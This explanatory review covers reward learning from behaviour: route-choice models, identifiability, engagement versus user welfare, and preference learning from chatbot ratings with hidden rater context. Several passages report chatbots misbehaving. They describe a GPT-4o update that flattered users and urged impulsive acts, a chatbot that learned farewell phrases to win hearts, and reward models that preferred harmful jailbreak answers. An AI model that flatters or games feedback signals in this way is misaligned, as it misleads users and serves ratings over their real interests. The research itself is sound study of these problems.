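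They divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward for each. The best model's reward has two parts. A neural network calculates one part from the recorded features, so that part can be applied to any road. The other part is a separate number for every road segment, and these numbers make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters.

Some of these numbers correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate never closes and drivers use the road. The model learned a large bonus for that segment. Drivers presumably use it because they know the gate is open, not because they like the segment itself, but the bonus still leads to the right recommendation. A similar road in Syracuse closes occasionally, so no single number can be right for it every day.

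### What the improvement measures

Accuracy here means the share of trips for which the model's best route exactly matches the one the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.8 percent with the baseline to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of about 16 percent. For two-wheelers in nine test cities, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent, a relative gain of about 24 percent. Rawat and Rust describe the result as a 16–24 percent improvement in global route quality, but the 24 percent figure covers only those nine cities.

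An exact match is a strict test for a route of 100 segments. The average overlap between predicted and actual drives rose less, from 69 to 72 percent. In the nine test cities, the neural network alone raised accuracy on driving routes from 42.7 to 46.3 percent, and adding the numbers for individual segments raised it to 50.3 percent. Slightly more than half of the gain came from information about particular roads, which isn't available for a road that doesn't exist yet. The test trips were also on the same road network and in the same fortnight as the training trips, so they don't show how well the model would predict behaviour after the road network changed.

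### What the trips leave out

The model's travel times come from historical traffic, not from conditions on the day. If a driver leaves the motorway to avoid a jam that morning, the model therefore treats the choice as evidence that drivers prefer to avoid the motorway in general. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds that the platform influences which routes appear in the data, so those routes may not reflect the preferences of the wider population. If drivers follow the app's suggestions, the learner partly recovers the objective of the app's earlier routing software.

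GPS traces also reveal little about why someone is travelling. The review gives the example of a commuter who avoids a toll road. The toll may seem too expensive, but the commuter may also have to drop a child at school, lack a suitable vehicle or not know about the road. The road may also have been congested, or the GPS may have missed part of the trip. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the observed choice whichever of these six explanations is true.

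Hidden limits on behaviour cause a similar error. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an abstract example that translates easily to roads. Suppose a toll road is worth 2 more to delivery drivers than the alternative, but their firm lets them use it for at most 75 percent of trips. They use it for exactly 75 percent, and a learner that doesn't account for the limit infers an advantage of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the firm drops the limit, the drivers will use the toll road for 88 percent of trips, but the learner will still predict 75 percent.

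### How a second environment rules out false rewards

Now suppose that the record is complete and only potential shaping remains. Any reward that fits the behaviour in one environment differs from the true reward by β E₁[h(s')] − h(s) for some function h, where E₁ averages over the next state in that environment. Any reward that fits the behaviour in a second environment differs from it by β E₂[g(s')] − g(s) for some function g. A false reward can fit both only if

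β E₁[h(s')] − h(s) = β E₂[g(s')] − g(s) for every state s and action a.

Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if constant functions are the only solutions. They prove that the two policies then identify the reward up to a constant, provided both agents have the same reward. With n states and k actions, there are n × k equations for 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. The environments can also differ in how patient the agents are.

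For example, in the world with states L and R, suppose both doors work in the first environment and the door out of L is jammed in the second. Staying in L has the same effect in both, so its equation gives h(L) = g(L). The equation for moving out of L then gives h(R) = g(L). So h is constant, and the learner can rule out every reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant.

With the door jammed, both actions in L lead back to L, so any preference between them must come from the immediate reward. An agent with the true reward chooses each action half the time, while one with the shaped reward, which gives 9 for moving out of L, would almost always try the door.

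The second environment may not differ enough from the first. Suppose a third room, C, has doors to L and R that work in both environments. The jammed door from L to R still implies that h(L) = h(R), but h(C) can be anything. For example, the learner could add 9 to the reward for entering C, subtract 1 for staying there and subtract 10 for leaving, and the new reward would still fit both records. A third environment in which the door from C to L jams would rule out such changes.

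A very small difference between environments can be enough to identify the reward in theory but of little use in practice. If the door out of L sticks once in every 100 attempts, an agent in L tries it 71.0 percent of the time with the true reward and 71.7 percent with the shaped one. A learner would need about 18,000 decisions in L for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Cao and colleagues likewise point out that the equations amplify errors in the estimated policies when the environments are nearly alike.

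Trips to different destinations don't remove the shaping, even though they might seem to provide millions of environments. Without discounting, shaping adds the same amount, h(office) − h(home), to every route from home to the office, so no number of trips can determine h. This doesn't matter for recommending a route, but it does for predicting which of two supermarkets someone will drive to, because the two trips end in different places.

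### Choosing which environments to observe

In 2022, Paul Rolland and colleagues extended the study of identifiability to several experts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in general, a learner must identify the reward up to a constant to predict behaviour under every small change to the transition probabilities and any limits on behaviour. They also show that a restriction on the form of the reward can replace the second environment. For example, if the reward is known to depend only on being in R, a single number describes it, and behaviour with working doors determines that number exactly. A wrong restriction, like a wrong anchor action, can lead to a wrong reward.

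In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environments to watch the expert in. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

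In one test, a simulated expert had to reach one of three goals, and the learner could choose among 100 random mazes. A version of the learner without the initial cycle did as well in the worst maze after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze like this, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it doesn't prefer any of the squares it can reach.

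In another test, the environments all revealed the same information about the reward, so choosing between them gave no advantage. Villin and colleagues also prove that if a new environment depends on some part of the reward that none of the available ones reveal, more demonstrations can't remove the resulting error.

An offline learner can't request demonstrations, but Villin and colleagues have a version of their method that picks all the environments in advance. A company with trip records from hundreds of cities could perhaps use something similar to decide which cities' records to clean and label first.

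### When travellers differ between cities

Combining records from several environments requires the reward to be the same in all of them. This condition can fail even if people's preferences don't vary by location, because cities may have different mixes of travellers. Suppose commuters value each minute saved at 0.3, other travellers value it at 0.1, and nobody cares what kind of road they use. The record omits the purpose of each trip.

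| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved by the motorway | 10 | 5 |
| Share of travellers who are commuters | 80% | 20% |
| Commuters who take the motorway | 95% | 82% |
| Other travellers who take the motorway | 73% | 62% |
| All travellers who take the motorway | 91% | 66% |

A learner that assumes the same reward in both cities estimates two numbers from two frequencies: the value of a minute and a general liking or dislike of motorways. The exact fit is 0.32 per minute and a dislike of 0.95, which together imply that travellers would accept a journey three minutes longer to avoid the motorway. The inferred value of time is higher than any traveller's, and the travellers have no such dislike of motorways.

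The error becomes visible when the road network changes. If a new junction in City B increases the saving there to 10 minutes, the learner predicts that 91 percent of travellers will use the motorway, as in City A, but 78 percent will.

More data can sometimes reveal the problem without such a change. Two environments supply 2n(k − 1) choice probabilities, while the reward has only nk − 1 unknown numbers apart from the constant. There are n(k − 2) + 1 more probabilities than unknowns, so there may be no single reward that fits them all. If there is none, that is a sign that the reward, the context or the model differs between the environments. The two cities cannot reveal the problem this way, because they provide only two frequencies for two unknowns.

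Barnes and colleagues fitted a separate reward to each region, which doesn't require regions to be the same. Their regional models were less accurate outside their own regions, and Barnes and colleagues see this as a sign of local preferences. That may be right, but different mixes of commuters and other travellers could have the same effect. Fitting separate rewards also makes no use of the differences between regions that could have helped to identify a shared reward.

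A travel survey could supply the missing trip purposes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that surveys often cover only one or two days per household, while GPS can follow the same person for longer. It recommends combining the two sources, using a model of how each selects and distorts trips. Following individuals can also help separate commuters from others, as with the hidden types of bus.

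### Predictions that do not need the exact reward

A learner may not need to identify the reward to predict the effect of a particular change. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show that the data can determine some counterfactuals, or predictions about changed circumstances, even when they don't determine the reward. They give examples of counterfactuals that the data can and can't determine, both for firms entering or leaving a market and for farmers choosing how to use their land.

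If the transition probabilities stay the same, adding a known bonus to some actions changes the true reward and the shaped reward by the same amounts, so the two still differ only by shaping and predict the same new behaviour. The same is true if an action is removed and the others still lead where they did before. A learner can therefore predict the response to a known toll or a closed road without knowing h, as long as the model is otherwise right.

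But changing a reward by a percentage can make equivalent rewards predict different behaviour. Suppose the reward for moving is halved in both L and R. With the true reward, the agent then leaves R 22 percent of the time, but the shaped reward predicts 39 percent. Changing where an action leads, as the jammed door does, can have the same effect. Data that don't determine a prediction may still narrow it to a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the narrowest possible range for outcomes such as a policy's average effect on people's welfare.

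When drivers' purposes are hidden, even predictions that shaping does not affect can be wrong. Suppose half of a city's drivers are commuters, who choose the motorway, the ring road and the riverside road in shares of 50, 45 and 5 percent. The other drivers choose them in shares of 10, 10 and 80 percent. If the motorway closes, a learner that fits one reward to everyone predicts that the motorway's traffic will split in proportion to the overall use of the other two roads, which would put 39 percent of all drivers on the ring road. The actual figure is 51 percent, because most of the displaced drivers are commuters, who rarely take the riverside road.

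Even the 51 percent figure is correct only if the ring road doesn't slow down. As *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out, drivers who respond to a closure also change one another's travel times, so a planner has to recalculate traffic and route choices together. The review found little evidence on how well inferred rewards predict responses to real changes like this, or how well they transfer from one road network to another.

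## Viewing logs and clicks when the user's intent is not recorded

A Google Maps trip has a recorded destination, so the learner knows where the driver wanted to go. A video app's log lists what someone watched and for how long, but not what they came for or whether they were glad they stayed. Platforms often treat time spent as a sign that people want more of the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even for a platform that aims only to benefit its users.

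### Sessions of equal length

In the model, a user watches one item after another. If an item triggers the impulse to watch another, the user continues without thinking about stopping. Otherwise, the user decides whether to continue based on considered preference. The user also relies on considered preference when deciding whether to open the app, and correctly anticipates that impulse may take over later.

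The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to a user who still wants to watch.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to watch another, which the authors call moreishness.

A session has two phases. The user first watches an average of 1/(1 − q) items that they want, and gains v − W from each. Impulse then keeps them watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average. They get nothing from these and lose W on each. So

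average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose v is 3, W is 1, and the app can offer guitar lessons or celebrity clips.

| | Guitar lessons | Celebrity clips |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of still wanting more, q | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness, p | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Items the user wanted | 4 | 2 |
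| Items watched on impulse | 1 | 3 |
| Session length | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit | 7 | 1 |

More data on session lengths would not distinguish the two kinds of content in this log, although one is worth seven times as much to the user. The total length is the sum of two independent phases, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping p and q leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. The unobserved context is whether the user has already had enough.

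Kleinberg and colleagues treat a user's considered preferences as what the user really wants. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said people must share, and it could not be inferred from any viewing log.

### When longer sessions are better

If impulse plays no part and every item is equally valuable, longer sessions mean that users want more items, so raising engagement raises welfare. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, sessions get longer and users get less from them. Raising p from 0 to 0.8 for the celebrity clips lengthens the average session from two items to six and cuts the benefit from 4 to 0. If p rises any further, users stop opening the app, so a platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until use suddenly collapsed.

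Gripping content can also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose the value of a clip is 2 + 2p instead of 3. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the benefit rises from 2 to 3. It then falls to 0 at about p = 0.84, while session length keeps increasing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of tutorials where a short one would do. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Session lengths alone can't show whether these conditions hold.

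A richer record can contain clues about impulse. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their weakness for immediate rewards. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, but the paper's learner gives a 59 percent probability that the person prefers the café. Routes provide some of the evidence in such cases. Someone who takes a long way round to the café may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. In a viewing log, turning off autoplay could similarly suggest that the viewer is avoiding temptation.

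### A listener who has to refuse songs she likes

In Shirali (2025), *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, users try to correct the system themselves. One example is a listener who wants calm music while she works and a singer she likes when she relaxes later. The singer's songs distract her from work but keep her listening for longer. Her intent in each session is a hidden type that the system has to infer from the recommendations she accepts. She uses her considered preference to decide whether to accept a recommendation, but how long she then listens depends on impulse.

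The system aims for long listening times, so it keeps recommending the singer if it expects her to accept. Suppose that while she works, a calm recommendation is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Refusing the singer costs her 8 now but gains her 2 on every later recommendation. Shirali shows that refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead more than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

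recommendations, which is 10/2 = 5 here and corresponds to a discount factor of 0.8. A less patient listener accepts the singer every time, and the system never finds out that she wanted something else. This threshold applies when so many other users want the singer that the system recommends those songs by default.

A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose pressing it lowers her reward by 1, and the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm music. She can then signal her intent while still accepting nearly half of the singer's songs, and the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5.

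A learner that treats her record as a direct statement of her preferences will misjudge them whether or not she is patient. If she is patient, the record contains refusals of songs she likes, and if she isn't, it suggests that she prefers the singer while she works. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the system knows how each type of user behaves, so steering a real system is probably harder.

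### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. The ranking predicted behaviour such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it.

The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

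Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. Time spent therefore seems a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want, although those experiments covered the timeline as a whole.

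The result fits the model of impulse and considered preference, but it does not show why users engaged with a tweet. Someone may reply to an angry tweet on impulse, or because they follow the subject for work. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and each comparison covered a single moment.

### Thumbs and hearts as training signals

Chatbot companies can use ratings from ordinary users as a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

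The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It did not report testing the update without the ratings.

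OpenAI did not go so far as to say that the ratings misled the model because they lacked the users' circumstances. Suppose two people tell the chatbot that they are quitting their jobs, one with a better offer and the other after a bad week. If only the first likes an enthusiastic reply, recording their circumstances would let a learner distinguish them. If both give it a thumbs-up, it would not help, because the rating would measure how pleasant the reply was to read. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lends some support to both explanations. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and also noted that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users in every context.

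Meta ran a more controlled comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from users. Users gave one to about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training. In a live test, the two versions trained with it received 9.7 and 28 percent more hearts than the one trained without it, but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

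When the researchers pushed this too far, the chatbot began ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts as they closed a conversation, which suggests a hidden confounder. A satisfied user who is about to leave may both prompt a farewell and give a heart, and the learner then attributes the heart to the farewell.

Ratings can also conflict with what users think later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that risked distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude wrote whole romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged, and some users later regretted sending messages it had drafted. Among rated conversations, the risky ones got more thumbs-up than average. But this compares different conversations, not different replies to the same message, so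 the people who have risky conversations may just rate more generously. They may also really want to defer to the chatbot, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

### What users write next

A user's next message can reveal what the first one left out. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback. Praise was a poor guide to quality because users often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

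Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. In one comparison, using the complaints raised the score from 6.4 to 6.9 on short questions but lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4 on longer, more detailed ones. One explanation they offer is that detailed requests already state more of what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken intent may follow the instructions less closely.

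Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual evaluations hide the value of user feedback. They had two models revise answers that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one. In cases where only the revision based on feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller. The judge saw the user's request but not the complaint, so it was missing the same information the model had lacked when it wrote the original answer. These figures are rough, because another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on the real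 conversations.

Before running this test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that did not apply to everyone asking the same question, keeping only 47.9 percent. In one case they describe, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A learner that treats this as a general correction will give everyone vegan recipes, while one that discards it loses a fact about this user. Recording the diet as context and learning what people with that diet want would be better.

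### What extra data would identify

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are, counting how many people visit, and inserting breaks. In the example of guitar lessons and celebrity clips, any of these would reveal the difference that doesn't show up in session lengths.

| Measurement | Guitar lessons | Celebrity clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average session length | 5 | 5 |
| Average reported benefit of a ten-item session | 14.5 | −1.5 |
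| Share of people who open the app | 80% | 40% |
| Share of breaks after which the user leaves | 20% | 60% |

The survey figures assume that people report their benefit accurately. The figure for the share who open the app assumes that W is spread evenly between 0 and 3 across people and nobody opens the app on impulse. The last row assumes that the platform inserts breaks at random points in a session, and that a break always lets people decide by their considered preference whether to end the session.

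Platforms log return visits automatically, which makes them an attractive signal, but rewarding them may also encourage sycophancy. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company where most of them work. They chose replies using a balanced mix of signals, such as whether users gained insights, expressed appreciation or came back. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only to make users agree raised predicted return visits by 95 percent as much as the balanced mix did. Rewarding signals of this kind also made users write shorter messages, so the chatbot learned less about them. Hearts have a similar weakness. Han and colleagues chose them partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, but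 the farewells still occurred.

Asking users for their intent supplies the missing context but doesn't remove temptation. If the music app asks the listener whether she is working or relaxing, a learner can fit a separate reward to each context, as with the recorded contexts of sepsis patients. However, she may say that she is working and still listen to the singer for an hour.

If the app recommends songs at random, hidden circumstances can't influence which songs it offers. The learner can then identify how each song affects listening time on average, given the current mix of people working and relaxing. It still can't determine which listeners were working, or whether they were glad to have listened for longer.

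Stated preferences also depend on context. If the app asks the listener about her tastes while she is relaxing, she may name the singer, and applying that answer to her working hours would repeat the original mistake. Milli and colleagues' participants answered a survey about some twenty tweets, and they may have wanted different things while doing so than they want when scrolling through Twitter.

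Ranking by what people say they want can also have unwelcome effects. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by stated preference, the timelines became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side, but the researchers chose that rule themselves rather than deriving it from users' answers.

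## Comparisons of chatbot answers by raters with unrecorded aims

A thumbs-up applies to one answer, so it doesn't show whether the user would have liked a different answer more. Companies therefore also collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record contains the prompt, the answers and the choice, but usually not who the rater was or what they were looking for.

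Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the rater preferred that answer. The rater may have preferred it for the name, the advice or the fuller reply, and a learner that infers the wrong reason will reward the wrong thing in other answers.

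### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual method assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x,y), and that the rater prefers y to y' with probability

P(y preferred to y') = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y') − r(x,y))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It is also the soft-optimal rule for an agent with two actions and no future rewards to consider. The prompt is the state and each answer is an action. The choice doesn't affect what the rater sees next, so the long-run value of an answer is just its reward. The learner fits a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number, by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

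Potential shaping is harmless in this one-step problem because it can only add the same number to the reward of every answer to a given prompt, and answers to different prompts are never compared. The difficulties in this section therefore come from information missing from the record.

The company then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When λ is small, even a slight difference in reward can change the chatbot's behaviour considerably.

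### Ranking answers by how often they win

A rater's identity, instructions and mood can affect a comparison without appearing in the record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such influences hidden context and proves that a reward model trained without accounting for them ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and pairs drawn uniformly from all the answers.

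At the best fit, the model predicts each answer's actual number of wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

Suppose 60 percent of raters value answers A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and the other 40 percent value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Each rater always picks the answer they value more.

| Answer | Mean value | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
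|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 1.0 | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 0.2 | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A has the highest mean value and beats each alternative by a majority, but the reward model ranks B first. It predicts that B would beat A 58 percent of the time, although B does so only 40 percent of the time. If the learner removed C, A would come first, so an answer that every rater likes less than B decides whether B beats A. (The Borda counts in the table leave out an answer's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

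Voting rules can also reward dishonesty. If the raters who favour A falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's count would fall to 40 percent and A would win. An and Du (2026) argue more generally, in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that the loss function used in training acts as a voting rule, whether or not its designers intended one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model, also follows Borda count.

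Borda count reflects how highly each rater ranks an answer, not how much the answer matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. A model trained on their comparisons learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the students who need them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous, so giving less weight to extreme preferences is not always bad.

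The ranking does match the order of mean values if hidden context acts as noise that is independent between answers and has the same distribution for each. Information about grants violates this condition because its value varies much more between students than that of most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can always recover the order of mean values from such comparisons, because a rater who slightly prefers an answer and one who desperately needs it may make the same choice.

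### Learning a range of values for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of values for each answer instead of one score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed values. A wide distribution suggests that the answer's value depends on something missing from the record.

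The study tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The study combined the two halves without telling the model which instruction applied, then measured how much of the variation in value the text of the answers explained. In the model version that used means and standard deviations, the text explained 89 percent for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness ratings alone and 53 percent for the combination. In the other version, the figures were 63, 53 and 41 percent. Mixing the aims lowered the share in both versions, but the same 53 percent came from mixed aims in the first version and from harmlessness ratings alone in the second. The measure can therefore compare datasets, but it has no fixed threshold for detecting hidden context.

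The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, a model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

| Reward model | Training ratings | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score per answer | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
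| One score per answer | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, judged by its lowest 1 percent | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution by itself made the model more likely to prefer harmful answers. The improvement came from scoring each answer cautiously, using the 1st percentile of its distribution. In the version with means and standard deviations, this reduced the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 30.5 to 20.3 percent.

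This caution suits jailbreaks, where the answers that divide the two groups of ratings are often harmful. It could be a mistake in the admissions example, because it penalises any answer whose value varies widely, including one that a minority badly needs. The method also treats the values of the two answers as independent draws, although the same rater judges both with the same aim.

### An answer that wins but does harm on average

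Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how wrong the usual fit can be with only two types of rater. Suppose 70 percent of raters value an answer at 1 relative to the alternative, and the other 30 percent value it at −10. Its mean value is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 70 percent of raters who value the answer at 1 choose it 73.1 percent of the time, and the others almost never do. The answer therefore wins 0.7 × 73.1 = 51.2 percent of all comparisons, and its fitted score is ln(0.512/0.488) ≈ 0.05. A chatbot trained on this score will give the answer more often, although the answer does harm on average. If the minority valued it at −1,000, the mean value would be −299.3, but the fitted score would not noticeably change.

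A single reward fitted to all the raters' comparisons gives little weight to people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features, when the differences between paired answers are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' own weights, in which each rater counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. That variance is 0.20 in a comparison where the rater picks one answer 73 percent of the time, and it falls to near zero when the rater is almost certain to pick it.

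Suppose half the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of −1, while the others give accuracy a weight of 0 and friendliness a weight of 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness. But the second group has weaker preferences and chooses less predictably, so the usual fit gives friendliness about 0.23 times the weight of accuracy.

The sign estimator corrects this error by selecting the reward function that most often gives the chosen answer the higher score, rather than the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. In effect, it is fitted to predict which answer the majority prefers in each pair, regardless of the size of the majority. In the example, the majority always favours the more accurate answer, so the sign estimator correctly gives friendliness no weight.

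Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of mean values if preferences are symmetric around the mean. Symmetry requires that for every group that values an answer above its mean by some amount, an equally large group values it below the mean by the same amount. Two answers with the same mean value then each win half the time, because the deviations cancel, and raising one answer's mean gives it a majority.

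The method does not recover how much better one answer is than another. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it recovers the relative weights but not their overall scale, if the features vary enough. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons. Finding the exact solution can be very slow, so the researchers use a smooth approximation.

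The sign estimator does not help with the answer that 30 percent of raters value at −10, because it also ranks that answer first. The answer still wins 51.2 percent of comparisons. Preferences are not symmetric, since the majority's values are 3.3 above the mean and the minority's are 7.7 below it.

In their main test, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated people based on survey answers from real ones. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer either answer in 43,834 pairs. With about 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the fitted weights and the true average weights was 63 degrees with the usual method and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order was about 12 percent with the usual method and 8 percent with the sign estimator. This improvement is encouraging because the simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric,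 but 41 degrees is still a large error. A method that sorted raters into two types did better than the usual method but worse than the sign estimator, and it did worse with three or five types than with two.

### Why two answers are not enough to find the types

A company might prefer to find the types of rater and learn what each type wants. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this is impossible in general if each rater makes a single choice between two answers. If half the raters have certain feature weights and the other half have the opposite ones, the raters split 50–50 on every pair of answers. However many raters took part, the record would look the same as if nobody cared about any feature.

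Letting each rater choose among three answers can distinguish these cases. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, with lengths coded as −1, 0 and 1. Half the raters give length a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of −2.

| Raters | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| Weight of −2 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Both types together | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Raters who don't care about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

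Raters comparing any two of these answers would still split 50–50. But when shown all three, few choose the medium answer, because each type of rater prefers one of the extremes.

A single type of rater who dislikes medium answers could also produce shares of 44, 12 and 44 percent. This is impossible if reward is a weighted sum of features, because the medium answer's reward must then lie halfway between the other two. Pairwise data would also rule it out here, since such raters would choose the long answer over the medium one 79 percent of the time.

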